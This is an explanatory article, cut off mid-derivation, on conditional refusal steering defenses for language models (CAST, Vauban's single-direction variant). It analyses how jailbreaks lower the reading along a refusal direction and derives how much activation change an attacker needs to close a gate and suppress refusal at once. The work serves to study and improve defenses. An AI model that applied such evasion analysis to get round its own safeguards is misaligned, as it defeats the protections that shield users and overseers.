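# Refusal steering whose trigger and refusal vector share one activation direction

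## What is conditional refusal steering?

Conditional refusal steering is a method for making a language model decline harmful requests by changing the model's internal state while it runs. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give a harmful answer despite its training. Steering adds a defense on top of that training without changing the model's weights. A small program attached to the model checks the numbers the model computes as it processes a request. If the request appears harmful based on these numbers, the program adds a fixed vector to them, which pushes the model towards refusing. The method is called conditional because the program otherwise leaves the numbers unchanged.

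*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on a related technique, lists four defenses of this kind: CAST, AdaSteer, SafeSwitch and AlphaSteer. They differ in detail, but each needs a way to detect harmful inputs and a way to produce a refusal. A designer can derive these from separate measurements of the model or use one vector for both. Using one vector is simpler but may be fragile, because an input that moves the model's internal state along that vector could both switch off the defense and weaken the model's own refusal.

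### Activations, directions and the difference of means

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes an update from the activations it receives and adds it to them, so information accumulates across layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

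Many researchers assume that models represent concepts, at least roughly, as directions in this space of activations. A direction is a vector of length one. The reading along a direction $d$ is the dot product $h \cdot d$, which is the projection of the activation $h$ onto $d$. It is large and positive when the activation extends far along $d$, and near zero when the activation has almost no component along $d$. Researchers compare two vectors regardless of length using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

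The standard way to find a direction for a concept is the difference of means. One runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, averages the activations within each set and subtracts:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and later steering defenses build on their results. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference of means at every layer and at each template token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. From these candidates, they kept the one that did best on held-out prompts at stopping refusal when removed and causing it when added, with little other change in the model's behavior.

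To add the vector, the team replaced $h$ with $h + r$ for every token at the layer where they found $r$. To remove it, they replaced $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$ at all layers, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. This sets the component of $h$ along $\hat r$ to zero. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests refused far fewer after the removal and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

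In that answer, the model described yoga as a hazard as well as declining, which suggests a problem with the name "refusal direction". Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of their directions is unclear and that they might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their contrast data can't distinguish these possibilities, because the harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused. Later work looked for a separate harmfulness direction that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of whether it refuses. It is safer to define a refusal direction by its effect, as a direction that raises refusal when added to activations and lowers it when removed.

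By that definition, a model can have several refusal directions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and adding more helped little, but several distinct directions worked about equally well. Refusal in general was harder to control. Even five directions together, built from refusing and willing answers to the same harmless questions, failed to control it reliably. Directions built from harmful and harmless prompts did little to suppress refusals that the model had been instructed to give. In these two models, the choice of contrast data therefore strongly affects what a vector controls.

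The refusal vector also depends on how it is extracted. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared refusal vectors from the difference of means with vectors from two training procedures. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the vectors worked through largely the same internal connections of the model, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more, so two vectors can point in quite different directions and still do nearly the same thing.

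### Why steering needs a gate

The simplest defense one could build from a refusal direction is always-on steering, which adds the refusal vector $v$ to every input with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

As the yoga example shows, the added vector is the same whatever the user asks, so it pushes harmless requests towards refusal as well as harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on seven models in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, presented at ICLR 2025. Zephyr Beta refused 0.2% of harmless prompts without steering and 94.8% with it. Danube 3 Chat had the smallest increase, from 0.6% to 46.0%, but under steering it also refused the smallest share of harmful prompts, 77.1%.

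Lowering the steering strength $\alpha$ doesn't really solve the problem, because weak steering may not produce refusals at all and strong steering damages the text. In *CAST*, a worked demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues hosted by IBM, a model under always-on steering responds to a request for a short story about a dog by apologizing, asking for more context and saying that it cannot create stories. Its reply to a request for a dialogue about cats is barely coherent.

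*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), an independent test on four other small models, found similar side effects. It took harmful prompts that each model had answered and generated close variants of them. Some variants were still harmful, while others were benign but shared the original's sentence structure or alarming words. Without steering, the models answered 97% to 99% of the benign variants. Under always-on steering, this fell to 66.8% for Qwen 3B, 63.2% for Mistral 7B, 47.8% for Llama 8B and 28.4% for Gemma 4B. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also dropped by 6 to 22 percentage points, a loss of general ability that would make the defense hard to deploy however much it improved safety.

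The remedy is a gate, a rule that determines whether to steer, or how strongly, from a measurement of the activation.

### How CAST works

Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, is the gated method that Lee and colleagues proposed. Its formula adds one factor to always-on steering:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot \alpha \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is the refusal vector (the paper's term is "behavior vector") and $c$ is the condition vector, which the defense compares with the activation but never adds to it. The term $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine between that part and the whole activation. The step function $f$ gives 1 if this similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so the defense adds the refusal vector either at full strength or not at all.

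The two vectors come from different data. For $v$, the team took 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and attached to each one 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 typical openings of a willing answer, giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. For instance, a question about dark matter appears once with the beginning of an apology and once with the beginning of an explanation. The team averaged the activations over the attached opening only. Both sides of a pair contain the same instruction, so they differ in whether the answer refuses or complies, not in whether the request is harmful.

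For $c$, the contrast is between kinds of request, and no answers are involved. The team generated 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random harmless Alpaca instruction. This time they averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt. The model-written harmful prompts also differ from Alpaca's everyday instructions in topic and style, so a vector that separates the two sets may pick up some of those differences.

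Lee and colleagues extracted a vector from these data using principal component analysis instead of the difference of means. At each layer, they subtracted the overall average from every activation, stacked the positive and negative examples alternately, and took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the centered activations vary most. If the contrast between the two sets is the largest source of variation, that direction runs from one set to the other. Its sign is arbitrary, because $-c$ is as good a solution as $c$.

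The team used a grid search to place the gate. The search tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison sign (steer when the similarity is above the threshold, or when it is below) and keeps the one that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts. Separation is measured by F1 score, which penalizes both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The team searched only the first half of the layers and set the strength and position of the push by hand. In Hermes 2 Pro, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the gate ended up at layer 7 and the push at layer 15 and layers 17 to 24.

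The direction of the threshold comparison differs between models. In Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, the gate opens when the similarity exceeds 0.031. In OLMo SFT and Hermes 2 Pro, it opens when the similarity falls below 0.04 and 0.048, respectively. Harmful prompts align less with the condition vector in these two models, so an attack would have to raise the similarity rather than lower it to close the gate.

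The program checks the condition once, during the model's first pass over the prompt. If the condition holds, the program adds $v$ in every later pass, which steers each token of the answer. Otherwise, the model writes the whole answer unsteered, regardless of what the answer contains.

The same method can enforce rules other than refusing harmful requests. Developers can build condition vectors for narrower subjects, such as hate speech or legal advice, and join them with "or" so that the model refuses a request that matches any of them. They can also reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything outside one subject.

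### What the gate measures

The similarity in CAST's formula looks more complicated than it is. Written out, the projection is

$$\mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{|c|^2}\, c$$

and its length is $|c \cdot h| / |c|$. The dot product of $h$ with its own projection is $(c \cdot h)^2 / |c|^2$. Putting these into the definition of the cosine gives

$$\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{(c \cdot h)^2 / |c|^2}{|h| \cdot |c \cdot h| / |c|} = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{|h|\,|c|} = |\cos(h, c)|$$

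as long as $c \cdot h$ is not zero. The gate measures the absolute cosine between the activation and the condition vector.

The square in the numerator removes the sign, so activations with cosines of 0.05 and −0.05 to $c$ get the same similarity score. This suits a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, but it also means the gate responds the same way to "strongly harmful" and "strongly the opposite of harmful", if the vector has such an opposite. The score also does not depend on the activation's length, since doubling $h$ doubles its projection onto $c$ without changing the similarity.

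In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projection through a hyperbolic tangent before computing the similarity, "for more predictable behavior", so the identity above is exact for the printed formula but only approximate for the software. The function $\tanh$ leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. If all the entries of the projection are small, the similarity stays close to the absolute cosine. If some are large, the squeezed vector no longer points exactly along $c$, and two activations with opposite readings can get somewhat different scores.

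Lee and colleagues' demonstration sets up Hermes 2 Pro to refuse legal questions, using a gate at layer 7 that opens when the activation's similarity to the condition vector is below 0.038. Taken as a cosine, 0.038 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, so activations on both sides of the threshold are nearly perpendicular to the condition vector. The four legal questions scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and the four harmless requests between 0.039 and 0.042. The gate sorted all eight correctly, but the request for a dog story cleared the threshold by little more than 0.001. On the larger set used to tune it, the gate made some errors, with an F1 score of 0.829. Similarity scales also vary between models. The threshold for harmful prompts in Zephyr Beta was 0.558, so a margin of 0.001 isn't comparable between the two models.

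### CAST's original results

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca. None of these prompts were used to build the vectors. The table shows the refusal rates of three of the models.

| Model | Prompts | No steering | Always-on steering | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
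| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | harmful | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| | harmless | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | harmful | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% |
| | harmless | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | harmful | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | harmless | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |

The gate removes nearly all the unwanted refusals. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained heavily for safety, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones, so steering brought three weakly protected models to about that level without retraining. However, the gate lowers the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 7 to 15 points compared with always-on steering. Most of that drop presumably comes from harmful prompts on which the gate stayed closed.

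The figures look somewhat better than they might in use, for two reasons. First, the team counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier flagged it or if it contained any of a list of words, including "sorry", "harmful" and "illegal". An answer that complies with a harmful request may well contain such a word, so the figures for harmful prompts are probably a little high, with and without steering. Second, the harmless prompts were Alpaca instructions, which are mostly far from anything dangerous and come from the same dataset as the harmless examples for the condition vector.

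The gate makes more mistakes on benign prompts that share words or structure with harmful ones. When Canesse and colleagues tested CAST on such prompts, Mistral 7B answered 91.4% of them, Qwen 3B 82.4%, Gemma 4B 76.8% and Llama 8B 70.8%. All four models did much better than under always-on steering, but CAST still blocked about a quarter of the benign prompts that Llama 8B would otherwise have answered. This loss was barely visible on MMLU, where Llama 8B's score fell by 0.07 points.

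The original test also didn't include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, and a good score on ordinary prompts is little evidence of how well the defense would handle them. Other teams later tried CAST on jailbreaks.

### The version with one shared direction

CAST as published uses separate vectors for the trigger and the refusal. The formula has a different symbol for each, the team extracted them from different data, and IBM's demonstration loads them from separate files. The method does not require the two vectors to be related, but they may still point in similar directions, because harmful requests are also the ones that safety-trained models tend to refuse.

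The name "CAST" is also used for a different design in Vauban, a software toolkit for finding, removing and steering directions in language models. Vauban's documentation credits CAST to the IBM paper, but according to its *Steering*, "Standard CAST uses the same direction for both detection" and steering. The program projects the activation onto the refusal direction, sorts the result into four zones from green to red, and adds more of that direction as the projection increases. Vauban's *Glossary* also defines CAST as a defense that monitors the projection onto the refusal direction. *Part 8 — Model Diffing and Enhanced Defense*, a chapter of the toolkit's course, includes a separate condition direction as an optional setting under the name AdaSteer, another of the gated defenses.

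This description is wrong about the paper by Lee and colleagues, but it is accurate enough about a defense that people can install and run. That defense differs from the published design in more than the number of vectors.

| | CAST as published (Lee and colleagues) | Single-direction version (Vauban) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector read | condition vector, from harmful and harmless prompts | refusal direction |
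| Vector added | refusal vector, from refusing and complying openings | the same refusal direction |
| Quantity compared with the threshold | roughly the absolute cosine, without sign | the projection, with sign |
| Time of the check | once, on the prompt | token by token during the answer |
| Strength of the push | all or nothing | can rise with the reading |

A single direction seems fit to serve as both the trigger and the refusal vector. Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, the two classes a detector must tell apart, and then showed that adding it produces refusals. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, the model they examined most closely, the activation's cosine with that direction was very high on harmful instructions and far lower on harmless ones. The Vauban course recommends separate directions on grounds of accuracy, because the best vector for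 detecting harm may not be the best one for causing refusal.

The single-direction version is the design whose safety is in question. With $\hat r$ for the refusal direction and $g$ for the gate, its formula is

$$h' = h + g(\hat r \cdot h)\,\alpha\,\hat r$$

CAST uses one vector, $c$, to determine when to steer and another, $v$, to steer the model toward refusal. Here, $\hat r$ serves both purposes. The unsteered model's refusals also depend on $\hat r$.

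## Why can one shared direction disable the trigger and the refusal together?

The argument against using a single direction concerns the reading $x = \hat r \cdot h$ and has four premises:

1. The gate opens when the reading is high and stays closed when it is low.
2. The program adds the refusal vector only while the gate is open.
3. Without steering, the model refuses when the reading is above some level and complies when it is below.
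4. An attacker can change a harmful request so that the reading falls while the request stays harmful.

An attacker who changes the input so that the reading along the shared direction falls far enough therefore keeps the trigger from activating steering and also stops the unsteered model from refusing.

### Evidence that jailbreaks lower the reading

Premises 1 and 2 describe the design, while 3 and 4 are empirical claims about models. Arditi and colleagues support premise 3 with experiments that add and remove the refusal direction. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) adds a finer-grained test, using a direction linked to a training method that makes reasoning models resist jailbreaks. Adding this direction more strongly to the original model made it refuse more jailbreak prompts, and subtracting it more strongly from the trained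 model made that model comply more. Small additions or subtractions had little effect. This is roughly what one would expect if prompts lie at different distances from a refusal threshold.

Evidence for premise 4 comes from Arditi and colleagues, who ran 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat with and without a jailbreak string, which is added text that stops the model from refusing. The string lowered the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless instructions, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. When the jailbreak string was present, the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction attended less to the harmful instruction and more to the string.

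That result covers one model and one string, but later work found the same effect more widely. Coalson and Hong (2026) measured six jailbreaks in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, and all six reduced the activation's cosine with the refusal direction in most cases, by up to 83%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports a marked decline at the prompt's last token.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, partly explain how this happens. They split the model's internal computations into many features, each responding to a fairly specific kind of content, and looked for those that refusal depends on. Switching off a single such feature turned up to 82.5% of refusals into compliance. When a jailbreak reworded a refused request, other active features inhibited the most important refusal features, whose activation fell by up to 80%, two to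 four times as strongly as before. Strengthening the inhibition directly, with the prompt unchanged, also increased harmful compliance. A low reading therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model found nothing harmful in the request, since something else in the prompt may be suppressing the signal.

These experiments used unsteered models with no gate, and the refusal signal fell when the jailbreaks succeeded. A gate that reads the refusal direction could therefore close under such an attack even if the attacker didn't know the gate existed.

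### The cost of an attack in a linear model

A simple linear model can show how much harder the defense makes an attack, which doesn't follow from the premises alone. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from the literature.

Suppose a harmful request produces the reading $x_0$. The gate opens at readings of $\tau_g$ or more, and the unsteered model refuses at readings of $\tau_r$ or more. Two margins describe the request's position:

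$$a = x_0 - \tau_g, \qquad b = x_0 - \tau_r$$

The gate margin $a$ is how far the reading must fall before the gate closes. The refusal margin $b$ is how far the reading must fall before the unsteered model stops refusing. While the gate is open, the program adds $\alpha$ to the reading.

The cost of an attack is the length of the smallest displacement of the activation that ends in compliance. A displacement $\delta$ changes the reading by $\hat r \cdot \delta$, which can never be larger in size than $\delta$ itself. The cheapest way to lower the reading by some amount is therefore to move the activation by exactly that amount, straight against $\hat r$. This reduces the problem to one dimension, and the costs follow:

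- **No defense.** The model complies once the reading has fallen by $b$, so the cost is $b$.
- **Always-on steering.** The program has raised the reading by $\alpha$, so it must fall by $b + \alpha$.
- **Gated steering with a shared direction.** The attacker can close the gate, which takes $a$, but must also get past the model's own refusal, which takes $b$. One movement counts towards both, so this route costs the larger of the two, $\max(a, b)$. The alternative is to leave the gate open and overpower the push, at a cost of $b + \alpha$. The attacker takes the cheaper route, so the cost is $\min(\max(a,b),\, b+\alpha)$.

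The table gives two examples with a push of $\alpha = 8$.

| Design | Cost | $a=3,\ b=4$ | $a=3,\ b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | $b$ | 4 | 1 |
| Always-on steering | $b+\alpha$ | 12 | 9 |
| Gated steering, shared direction | $\min(\max(a,b),\,b+\alpha)$ | 4 | 3 |

In the first example, the attacker has to lower the reading by 4 to overcome the model's own refusal. The gate closes after a drop of 3, so the gated defense adds nothing, although applying the same push to every input would triple the drop the attacker needs. In the second example, the unsteered model stops refusing after a drop of 1, but the gate stays open until the drop reaches 3, so the defense adds 2 to the drop the attacker needs.

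Subtracting $b$ from the gated cost gives the exact amount that the defense adds:

$$\min\big(\max(a-b,\,0),\ \alpha\big)$$

If $a$ is at most $b$, this is zero. Otherwise it is at most $a-b$, however large $\alpha$ is. Once the push is at least $a-b$, only the gate limits the protection, so raising the push from 8 to 800 would change neither of the gated costs in the table.

The starting reading $x_0$ cancels out of $a - b$, which equals $\tau_r - \tau_g$ for every request. With a strong enough push, the defended model refuses whenever the reading reaches the lower of the two thresholds. The defense then has the same effect as lowering the model's refusal threshold from $\tau_r$ to $\tau_g$, or no effect if $\tau_g is higher. It adds protection only if the gate opens at readings where the unsteered model would still comply. Harmless requests can also have such readings, and the defended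 model will refuse those too. The available protection is therefore limited by how high the readings of harmless requests go.

A graded gate has the same limit. In Vauban's version of the defense, the push can grow with the reading, but it is still zero below the lowest threshold. If $a$ is the distance to that threshold, then once an attacker has moved the activation by $\max(a,b)$, the model is unsteered and no longer refuses. The limit holds whatever the program does while the gate is open, even if it discards the model's answer and prints a fixed refusal.

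The model measures the difficulty of an attack as a distance between activations, but an attacker controls only text. Some displacements may be impossible to produce with any wording, and wording that produces a small displacement may be hard to find. The model is useful for comparing designs, but not for predicting how long an attack will take.

### Gated and always-on steering under attack

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares gated and always-on steering on real models, mainly Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information through the text in a recurrent state instead of using attention. The gate is a trained classifier that scores the prompt once, and the steering vector is a difference of means. Because the two use different directions, the experiment is evidence about how the gate limits steering, not about the trigger and the refusal failing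 together.

Three kinds of published jailbreak succeeded against the undefended model 98.0%, 81.5% and 87.0% of the time. Gated steering lowered these rates to 5.0%, 30.0% and 16.5%, and always-on steering gave the same figures. On benign prompts that sound harmful, always-on steering refused 86.0%, while gated steering refused 12.0%, the same as the undefended model. These prompts resembled the classifier's training data, and on a harder benign set the classifier raised false alarms on 21%. The linear model explains why the attack results were identical. As long as an attack doesn't cross the gate margin, the gate stays open and both designs apply the same push.

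Adaptive attacks, which target the defense itself, should affect always-on and gated steering differently, and they did. An adaptive attack on always-on steering failed outright, while one on the gated system raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3%. The gate can still be hard for an attacker to close. On Falcon-Mamba, it opened on all 100 prompts of an adaptive attack, and only 1.0% of the attacks succeeded. Bosco and Srinivasan also replaced steering with a fixed refusal message triggered by the same classifier. This worked about as well, which fits the conclusion that the gate limits how well the defense works.

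They describe such a defense as "bounded by its detector", because an attacker who gets past the detector then faces the undefended model. With a shared direction, the attacker does better than that, because lowering the reading by $a$ to close the gate also shrinks the model's own refusal margin from $b$ to $b - a$. In the first example above, only 1 of the original 4 remains. If the gate measured something unrelated to refusal, closing it would leave all 4 in place. Directions at an angle fall between these cases.

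Three other works make related arguments. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that a gate that compares the activation at one layer with a benign reference will miss any attack that places the activation inside that reference. This is nearly true by definition and concerns only the gate, not the model's own refusal. (Mitra has since reported errors that leave the paper's experiments unsupported, but the theoretical point doesn't depend on the experiments.) Coalson and Hong consider only the model's own refusal, which they call "fail-open" because suppressing one direction is enough to make the model comply. Vauban's *Attack-Defense Duality* notes that attackers remove the same direction that defenders monitor, but presents this as a reason to build both kinds of tool together, not as a weakness of the monitor. None of these works derives the two margins or the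 effort an attack requires.

### When a jailbreak has already beaten the model

The refusal margin $b$ is negative when the unsteered model already complies with a harmful prompt, which is the case the defense is meant to handle. Without steering, the attack takes no effort, so any effort it takes with steering is due to the defense.

How much remains depends on how the jailbreak worked. If it lowered the shared reading, it reduced both margins equally. In the second example, where $a=3$ and $b=1$, a jailbreak that lowers the reading by 2 leaves margins of $a=1$ and $b=-1$. The gate is still open, so the push restores the refusal, and the attacker must lower the reading by 1 more to close the gate. In the first example, where $a=3$ and $b=4$, lowering the reading closes the gate before the model complies. Any jailbreak that makes that model comply by lowering the reading has therefore already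 switched off the defense.

A jailbreak can also succeed in other ways, for instance by raising $\tau_r$ so that the model complies at readings where it would normally refuse. This leaves the gate unchanged. With $a=3$, $b=-2$ and $\alpha=8$, the gated cost is 3 and depends only on the gate, as it does for any push of 5 or more. If the push were between 2 and 5, the easiest attack would be to overpower it, and the gated cost would be $\alpha - 2$. A push of 2 or less would leave the model complying even with the gate open.

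Both outcomes occur in Bosco and Srinivasan's results. The jailbreak that succeeded against undefended Falcon-Mamba 98.0% of the time left the gate open on most prompts, and steering then restored the refusals. On RWKV-6, another recurrent model, a widely known jailbreak reduced the share of harmful prompts that opened the gate from 100% to zero, so the steering was never applied and its strength made no difference.

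### Where the premises can fail

The conclusion holds only as far as the premises do, and there are real models and defenses that break each of the following assumptions.

**The gate opens on high readings.** If a gate on the refusal direction opened on low or abnormal readings, lowering the reading could trigger the defense instead of disabling it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) treats unusual readings along that direction as a sign of attack. Lee and colleagues selected the side of the threshold by search, which gave the low side for two of the models described earlier.

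The linear model measures both margins at the same layer, but a defense may read one layer and steer others, as CAST does in Hermes 2 Pro. A change to the input can then shift the two margins by different amounts. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of activity at earlier layers and tokens that often persists when an attack has suppressed the final refusal signal. A gate that reads this pattern could still activate steering after the model's own refusal has failed. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B are closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A gate at layer 12 can therefore hardly avoid reading both.

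**The gate checks only once.** If the gate reads only the prompt, an attacker only has to keep the reading low there. Chua and colleagues found that signs of harmfulness return while the model writes its answer, even after jailbreaks that had hidden them in the prompt. For two of the three jailbreaks they studied, the refusal signal also returned strongly, but too late to make the unsteered model refuse. A gate that checks every token, as Vauban's does, could open at that point and add the refusal vector, so the attacker would have to keep the reading low throughout the answer. However, Bosco and Srinivasan check only once because tokens generated after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate on every token would keep firing and pull all answers towards refusal. Mitra points out that repeated checks also don't help while the activation still looks benign.

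The assumption that refusal is linear in one direction is probably the weakest. One jailbreak that Chua and colleagues studied succeeded even though the reading along the refusal direction stayed high at layer 27. It lowered the reading along the harmfulness direction instead. A gate on the refusal direction would presumably have stayed open, so there would have been no coupled failure. Vauban's documentation also describes a range of readings in which stronger steering makes a harmful answer more likely. In Bosco and Srinivasan's tests, jailbreaks that give the model a persona still succeeded 30.0% of the time against a single direction. Suppressing a second, persona-related direction reduced this to 17.5% on Falcon-Mamba, but the improvement didn't carry over to two other architectures.

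Still, a model with several refusal directions isn't automatically safer. Coalson and Hong removed one direction from each of four ordinary chat models, and attack success rose sharply in all of them, so any other directions didn't make up for the loss. To change this, they trained models in rounds, each time finding a direction that refusal depended on, blocking it along with all the earlier ones, and training the model to refuse without them. Average attack success across six jailbreaks fell to 1.6%. In a model trained this way, lowering the activation along one direction may keep the trigger from firing without removing the model's ability to refuse.

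## How different must the two directions be?

The obvious remedy for a shared direction is to give the gate a condition vector of its own. That vector may still point partly along the refusal direction, so a designer needs to know how the cost of an attack changes with the angle between the two. Let $c$ be the condition vector and $r$ the refusal direction, both scaled to length one, and let $\rho = c \cdot r$ be the cosine between them. (If the gate opens on low readings, as in two of the CAST models, one reverses the sign of $c$ first.)

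### The cost of meeting both conditions

To get a harmful answer by closing the gate, an attacker now has to lower two readings with one displacement $\delta$:

$$c \cdot \delta \le -a, \qquad r \cdot \delta \le -b$$

As before, $a$ is the gate margin and $b$ the refusal margin. Moving the activation by $b$ directly against $r$ stops the unsteered model from refusing and lowers the gate's reading by $\rho b$, which closes the gate if $\rho b$ is at least $a$. Likewise, moving by $a$ directly against $c$ closes the gate and lowers the refusal reading by $\rho a$, which stops the refusal if $\rho a$ is at least $b$. So once $\rho$ reaches the smaller of $a/b$ and $b/a$, the smallest successful attack moves the activation by $\max(a,b)$, the same distance as with a shared direction.

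Below that value, neither movement does both jobs, and the cheapest displacement meets both conditions with nothing to spare. It lies in the plane of $c$ and $r$, because any other component would add length without changing either reading. Writing it as $\delta = -(xc + yr)$ turns the conditions into

$$x + \rho y = a, \qquad \rho x + y = b$$

with the solution $x = (a - \rho b)/(1-\rho^2)$ and $y = (b - \rho a)/(1-\rho^2)$. The squared length of $\delta$ works out to $xa + yb$, so the cost is

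$$|\delta| = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2\rho ab}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

The attacker can still leave the gate open and overcome the push by moving the activation by $b + \alpha$, so the attack needs only the smaller of the two distances. The table uses the first example from the single-direction model, with $a=3$, $b=4$ and $\alpha=8$. Its third column gives the gate margin left after a jailbreak moves the activation by 4 directly against $r$, just enough to stop the unsteered model from refusing.

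| Cosine $\rho$ | Angle | Gate margin left by a jailbreak aimed only at the model | Cost of an attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | −1 (gate closed) | 4 |
| 0.75 | 41° | 0 (gate just closes) | 4 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 | 4.16 |
| 0 | 90° | 3 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 5 | 7.02 |

Two vectors can therefore fail together without being identical. At an angle of 41 degrees, the attack needs no larger a change in the activation than it does with a single shared direction. This range of angles widens as the margins become less equal. In the second example, with $a=3$ and $b=1$, the size of the required change stays at 3 until the cosine drops below 1/3, at an angle of about 71 degrees.

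Making the vectors orthogonal also adds only limited protection. It increases the distance an attacker must move the activation from 4 to 5 (25%) in the first example, and from 3 to 3.16 in the second. The increase is at most 41%, which occurs when the two margins are equal, because an attacker who knows about both conditions can move diagonally and make progress on both at once. The attack becomes much harder only when the cosine is negative, so that lowering one reading raises the other. Always-on steering would require a distance of 12 in the first example, so below a cosine of about −0.83 the attacker does better to leave the gate open.

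The benefit is much larger against an attacker who doesn't know about the gate. With orthogonal vectors, the jailbreak in the table leaves the gate margin at 3, so the program still adds the refusal vector and restores the refusal. The angle hardly matters once a jailbreak has beaten the unsteered model. At that point $b$ is negative, and at any cosine of zero or more the attacker only has to remove whatever is left of $a$.

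### How much separation a designer can choose

The cosine in the formula is between the condition vector and the direction that the model's own refusal depends on. It does not involve the vector that the defense adds. If a designer keeps the trigger on the refusal direction but adds a different vector, the trigger and the added vector no longer share a direction, but the coupled failure remains. Changing the added vector only affects how hard it is to overpower.

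Orthogonality may also be out of reach. Suppose $r$ is a difference of means, as in the work of Arditi and colleagues. Then, up to a positive scale factor,

$$c \cdot r \;\propto\; c \cdot \mu_{\text{harmful}} - c \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the gate's average readings on harmful and harmless prompts. If the gate uses the same layer and token as the refusal direction and is tested on the same prompts, a cosine of zero means there is no gap. Any such gate with a higher average reading on harmful prompts therefore has a positive cosine with the refusal direction.

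The cosine can still be small, because a good detector needs a gap between classes that is large relative to the spread within each class. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a family of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The family runs from the plain difference of means to a version that gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference-of-means end than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They didn't test harmfulness or refusal. If the pattern holds there, tuning a gate for accuracy would also turn it away from the refusal direction, though not necessarily far enough.

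Building the two vectors from different data, as CAST does, doesn't guarantee separation either, because vectors with different origins can share the component that makes them work. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only the text and tokens from which they computed the vectors, for tasks that included refusal. Average success ranged from about 20% for vectors averaged over answers alone to 48% for vectors taken from the last token of a prompt. Where the answer-based vectors worked, their useful part was aligned with the direction found just before the model starts to produce the behavior.

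### When the gate and the refusal are at different layers

In Lee and colleagues' setup, CAST reads an earlier layer than those it steers. This does not necessarily separate the trigger from the refusal vector. The cosine between a condition vector from one layer and a refusal direction from another is hard to interpret, because the two vectors apply to different activations and the layers in between may have changed how information is represented.

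A valid comparison has to bring both directions to the same layer. For small displacements, the layers in between act approximately like a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, which holds the derivative of every number in the later activation with respect to every number in the earlier one. A displacement $\delta$ at the gate's layer arrives at the later layer as $J\delta$, and the refusal reading there changes by

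$$r \cdot (J\delta) = (J^\top r) \cdot \delta$$

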